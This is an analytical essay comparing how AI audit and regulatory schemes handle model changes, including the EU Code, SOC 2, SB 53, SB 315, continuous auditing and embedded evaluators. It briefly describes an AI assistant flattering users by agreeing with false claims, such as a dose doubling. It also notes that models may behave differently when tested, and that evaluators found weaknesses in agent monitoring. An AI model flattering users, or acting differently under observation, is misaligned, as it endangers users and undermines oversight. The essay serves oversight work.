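The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, has a more detailed list of triggers. Developers can sign it voluntarily to show that they meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. The European Commission has been able to enforce those duties since August 2026. The code's safety chapter covers the most capable models, and signatories send the Commission's AI Office a report on each one.

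A signatory must update the report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that its case for the model's safety no longer holds. The Code's examples include:

- a material change in the model's capabilities or tendencies, for instance through further training, new tools or more computing power per answer
- a material change in how people use the model or build it into other systems
- a serious incident or near miss involving this model or a similar one
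- new evidence that the earlier tests were less reliable than they seemed

If the developer makes the change deliberately, it must finish the new risk assessment and update the report before the change reaches the market. This is stricter than clause 8.2 of ISO/IEC 42001, which sets no such deadline. The list also includes further training and new tools, which the guidance in ISO/IEC 42001 omits. The developer still makes the first judgement about whether a change is "material", though the AI Office can question it.

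A signatory must also update the report on its most capable models at least every six months, with exceptions, for example if the model hasn't changed. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* has sections on model reporting and on managing changes to the framework itself. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, OpenAI commits to reconsider its reports at least every six months, and to revise them if further training changes a model's capabilities or a new integration increases risk. The AI Office receives the full reports but the public mostly doesn't, so outsiders have little evidence yet of how the rules work in practice.

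### Reports that cover a period

SOC 2, the American audit framework that xAI and Mistral name on their websites, schedules audits by date but covers every change made during a period. An accounting firm checks a company's controls against criteria for security and, if the company chooses, for availability, confidentiality, privacy and the accuracy of processing. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on a single date, while a Type 2 report covers whether they worked throughout a period, usually three to twelve months.

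One of the criteria, on change management, requires the company to authorise, test, approve and document changes to its software, data, infrastructure and procedures. The auditor takes the list of changes made during the period, looks for evidence that the list is complete, and tests a sample. Checking for completeness would help with a case like the Grok edit, which bypassed review. The report describes the tests and any exceptions, so customers learn far more from it than from an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. They can usually read it if they agree to keep it confidential.

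If each reporting period starts the day after the last one ends, the reports cover every change. But readers wait more than a year to learn of a change made in the first week of a twelve-month period. A developer could shorten the wait by ordering reports on three-month periods, which would cost roughly as much as more frequent audits.

SOC 2 audits test the company's own controls, so they have the same main weakness as ISO/IEC 42001 audits. If the control requires a colleague to approve each model update, and a colleague approved Calder's February training, the training passes.

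### Illinois keeps the yearly audit

Illinois SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, requires an independent auditor to check every year whether a large developer complies with its published safety framework. The National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* says the law's main duties, including this audit, begin on 1 January 2028. The law also adopts California's rule that a developer must produce a transparency report for each new or substantially modified frontier model.

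Like Gujarat, Illinois has a regulator that reads the audits and can punish the company. The developer publishes a redacted summary, and the full report goes to the state's emergency management agency and the Attorney General, who enforces the law. The state therefore sees more of these audits than a certification body publishes. Penalties run up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to EIN Presswire's *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards*, and auditors must have the right expertise and no financial conflict of interest.

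TechNet, a coalition of technology executives, objected that the Illinois law would have private auditors make "highly subjective determinations", according to WTOP News' *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026). The objection has some force, because an auditor who checks whether a developer followed a framework that mentions "substantial" changes has to interpret that word, as an ISO/IEC 42001 auditor does. OpenAI nevertheless endorsed the bill, as Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems* reports. Accounts differ on whether New York's similar law requires an audit. WTOP News describes a single audit when a developer becomes large enough to qualify, whereas Mondaq treats Illinois's audit requirement as the first of any kind.

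| Scheme | What starts a review | Deadline | Who judges that a change is large enough | What the review covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FDA change control plan | A change listed in the plan | Before release | The FDA, when it authorises the plan | Results of tests agreed in advance |
| SB 53 (California) | A new or substantially modified model | At or before deployment | The developer, by criteria it publishes | The developer's own view of catastrophic risk |
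| EU Code of Practice | A material change, an incident, new evidence or six months | Before release, for deliberate changes | The developer, subject to questions from the AI Office | The developer's full risk assessment |
| SOC 2 Type 2 | The end of the period | Depends on the contract | Nobody, since the auditor samples from all changes | Whether controls worked throughout the period |
| SB 315 audit (Illinois) | The calendar, from 2028 | Once a year | Not applicable | Compliance with the developer's framework |

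### Calder under two of these schemes

In the earlier example, Calder further trained its assistant in February 2027 without telling users, then launched a new flagship, Calder 5, in September. On the weakest reading of ISO/IEC 42001, nobody assessed the February version.

Suppose SB 53 applies to Calder, and Calder's framework counts a model as substantially modified when further training could make it better at hacking, weapons design or acting on its own. Training an assistant to be friendlier doesn't meet that test, so Calder publishes no report in February. A stricter threshold wouldn't help much. Even if every change to the weights required a report, Calder would summarise its assessment of catastrophic risks, which wouldn't measure how often the assistant agrees with a patient who wants to double a dose.

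SB 53 works better for the September launch because it requires Calder to publish its report on Calder 5 by launch day, nine months before the ISO/IEC 42001 auditors arrive. Researchers can read the report the same day and ask, for example, why it contains no test of the model's ability to operate a computer, but they can't require Calder to answer.

No regulator authorises change control plans for chat assistants, but suppose one had approved Calder's in January 2027. The plan lists training on users' ratings as an expected change. It requires a test of 200 conversations in which the user states something false, and the new version may agree with the user in at most 5% of them. The February version agrees in 9%, so Calder can't release it, and no pharmacist has to write in April to report the problem.

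That outcome depends on the plan including the 200 conversations. If the plan had contained only tests of requests from people who mean harm, as OpenAI's blocking tests mostly did in April 2025, the update would have passed and been released with a regulator's approval.

Calder 5 falls outside the plan because it can operate a computer, so Calder would need a new approval before launch. The FDA's target for an ordinary device clearance is 90 days of its own review time, more than three times the average interval between Anthropic's launches over the past year. A regulator working at the FDA's pace would delay many releases, including those that fix problems in earlier models.

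### Continuous auditing

Auditing without a fixed schedule is older than modern AI. Around 1990, Vasarhelyi and Halper described a system at AT&T's Bell Laboratories that continuously checked the company's billing data and alerted auditors to anything unusual.

A version for models would be fairly simple to design. Each time a new version goes live, the developer's systems would send the auditor an identifier for the weights, the system prompt, the filter settings and the test results. The auditor's software would raise an alarm if the live version had no matching approval. This would have caught the Grok edit within minutes. A certification body could ask for something similar today as an ordinary request for records. But the auditor would depend on a feed the developer controls and tests the developer chose. The GPT-4o update had approval and good scores, so it would not have raised an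 alarm.

The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), founded by the former OpenAI policy researcher Miles Brundage, made a broader proposal in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026). Brundage and colleagues define an audit as outside verification of a developer's safety and security claims, based on deep access to non-public information. They propose four levels of assurance, ranging from an audit of limited duration to continuous verification that would hold up even if the developer tried to deceive the auditors. They recommend the lowest level as a baseline for all frontier developers and the next level up as a near-term goal for the most advanced.

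Even the proposal's supporters don't expect continuous verification soon. Brundage and colleagues think the technical methods for the highest levels still need development and that the field needs many more qualified auditors.

### Embedded evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, pledged to let independent evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's. Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI. Later that month both companies signed a voluntary White House accord that commits them to work with outside auditors or evaluators.

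Apollo Research, an evaluation organisation, set out the reasoning in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). Outsiders have usually tested the final version of a model shortly before release. But by then the developer may have used the model internally for months, and many risks depend on the controls around a model, such as whether monitoring covers every use. Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. A yearly audit usually comes after release, so it too may follow months of internal use.

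The two companies had tried less ambitious arrangements before. In a pilot at OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, each sent one researcher, who worked on devices that had to stay on the premises. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, they found several weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring of its agents. OpenAI told them it had patched the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but neither organisation had verified this. OpenAI received a 61-page report, of which only a broad summary was made public.

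Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had started to receive employee-like access. OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire a month later. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* gives the terms for METR at Anthropic. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* and Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) give the terms for Apollo at OpenAI.

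| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| People | Six | Six, for four months |
| Access | Roughly that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams | Agreed claims, specific models and set periods |
| Restrictions | No customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | OpenAI may withhold data for technical, security or intellectual property reasons, and selects which staff can talk |
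| Publication | No veto, only narrow redactions that METR can question in public | Own conclusions, but OpenAI can redact confidential evidence |

Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so. Critics think this falls well short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, says in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, and that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards for such evaluations exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

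An embedded evaluator needs no trigger because it is already there when a model changes, but whether it notices the change depends on its scope. METR's first assessment at OpenAI covers only the company's largest reinforcement learning run so far, though METR can set its own priorities within that run. Apollo will test claims, for example that training did not reward models for working against their developers. Neither team would have much reason to look at a new blocking score in a filter. METR has broader access at Anthropic, and staff can share information with it, so it has a better chance there of hearing about a change that nobody classed as significant.

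Staff will share information only if they feel safe doing so. In October OpenAI dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were dismissed over how they communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes, according to Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*.

Anthropic sorts its evaluators into three tiers, and METR is in the highest. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, is in the lowest. It is reviewing one chapter of Anthropic's August risk report and needs approval to publish. Anthropic has also named the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that Anthropic and Accenture run a joint business group and that Anthropic will pay for Accenture's work. It adds that a group of evaluators has argued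 in an open letter against embedding firms that have other significant business with the lab.

By late November neither embedded programme seems to have produced a public report. METR's November report on Anthropic came from separate work that began earlier.

### The case for a yearly audit

Cost is the clearest argument for yearly audits. Six people working for four months spend about 500 working days, while Schellman estimates that a surveillance audit takes two to five days or more. A certification body that did a two-day audit for each of Anthropic's 14 launches in the past year would have spent 28 days on a client that now needs a few. Companies the size of Anthropic could afford that, but many of the smaller organisations covered by the same standard could not.

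Experienced auditors are scarce. The independent evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI rely on are a few small groups, mostly non-profits, and nobody has settled how to fund them. The temporary allowance for information security audits in ISO/IEC 42006 suggests that few auditors have led many AI audits. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs argues in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that a six-person team at a frontier lab will spend most of its capacity keeping up with the documents. More frequent audits by tired or inexperienced auditors could be worse than one careful audit a year.

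A subtler argument for yearly audits is independence. An auditor who clears every update becomes part of the release process and later has to judge decisions it helped make. People who share an office with a company's staff for months may also adopt the company's point of view. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, though it admits the comparison is imperfect. Bank examiners work for the state, whereas Anthropic chose METR. A yearly auditor keeps more distance, but the client chooses that auditor too, so yearly audits solve only part of the problem.

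The strongest argument is that a management system audit should test the process and leave each model to other checks. Medical device regulation divides the work this way. Since February 2026, the FDA's quality rules for device makers have incorporated ISO 13485, a management system standard, while the FDA reviews devices and change control plans separately. Illinois similarly separates its yearly audit from its reports on modified models. ISO 13485 auditors aren't expected to decide whether an update to brain-scan software is safe, so it seems unfair to blame an ISO/IEC 42001 auditor for missing a new version of a chatbot.

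This argument works only if the other checks exist, and for frontier models they are patchy. Under SB 53 and the EU Code, a review starts at the right moment, but the developer performs it and decides whether it is due. Both focus on the most extreme harms, so an update like GPT-4o's may get no outside check. The interval between audits also matters more as development speeds up. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), METR found that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier, so a year between audits now covers about twice as much development.

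A yearly auditor can still use the newer rules. If SB 53 covers the developer, the auditor could compare the developer's published threshold for a modified model with the developer's internal threshold for a new risk assessment, and ask about every change since the last audit that met only one of them.
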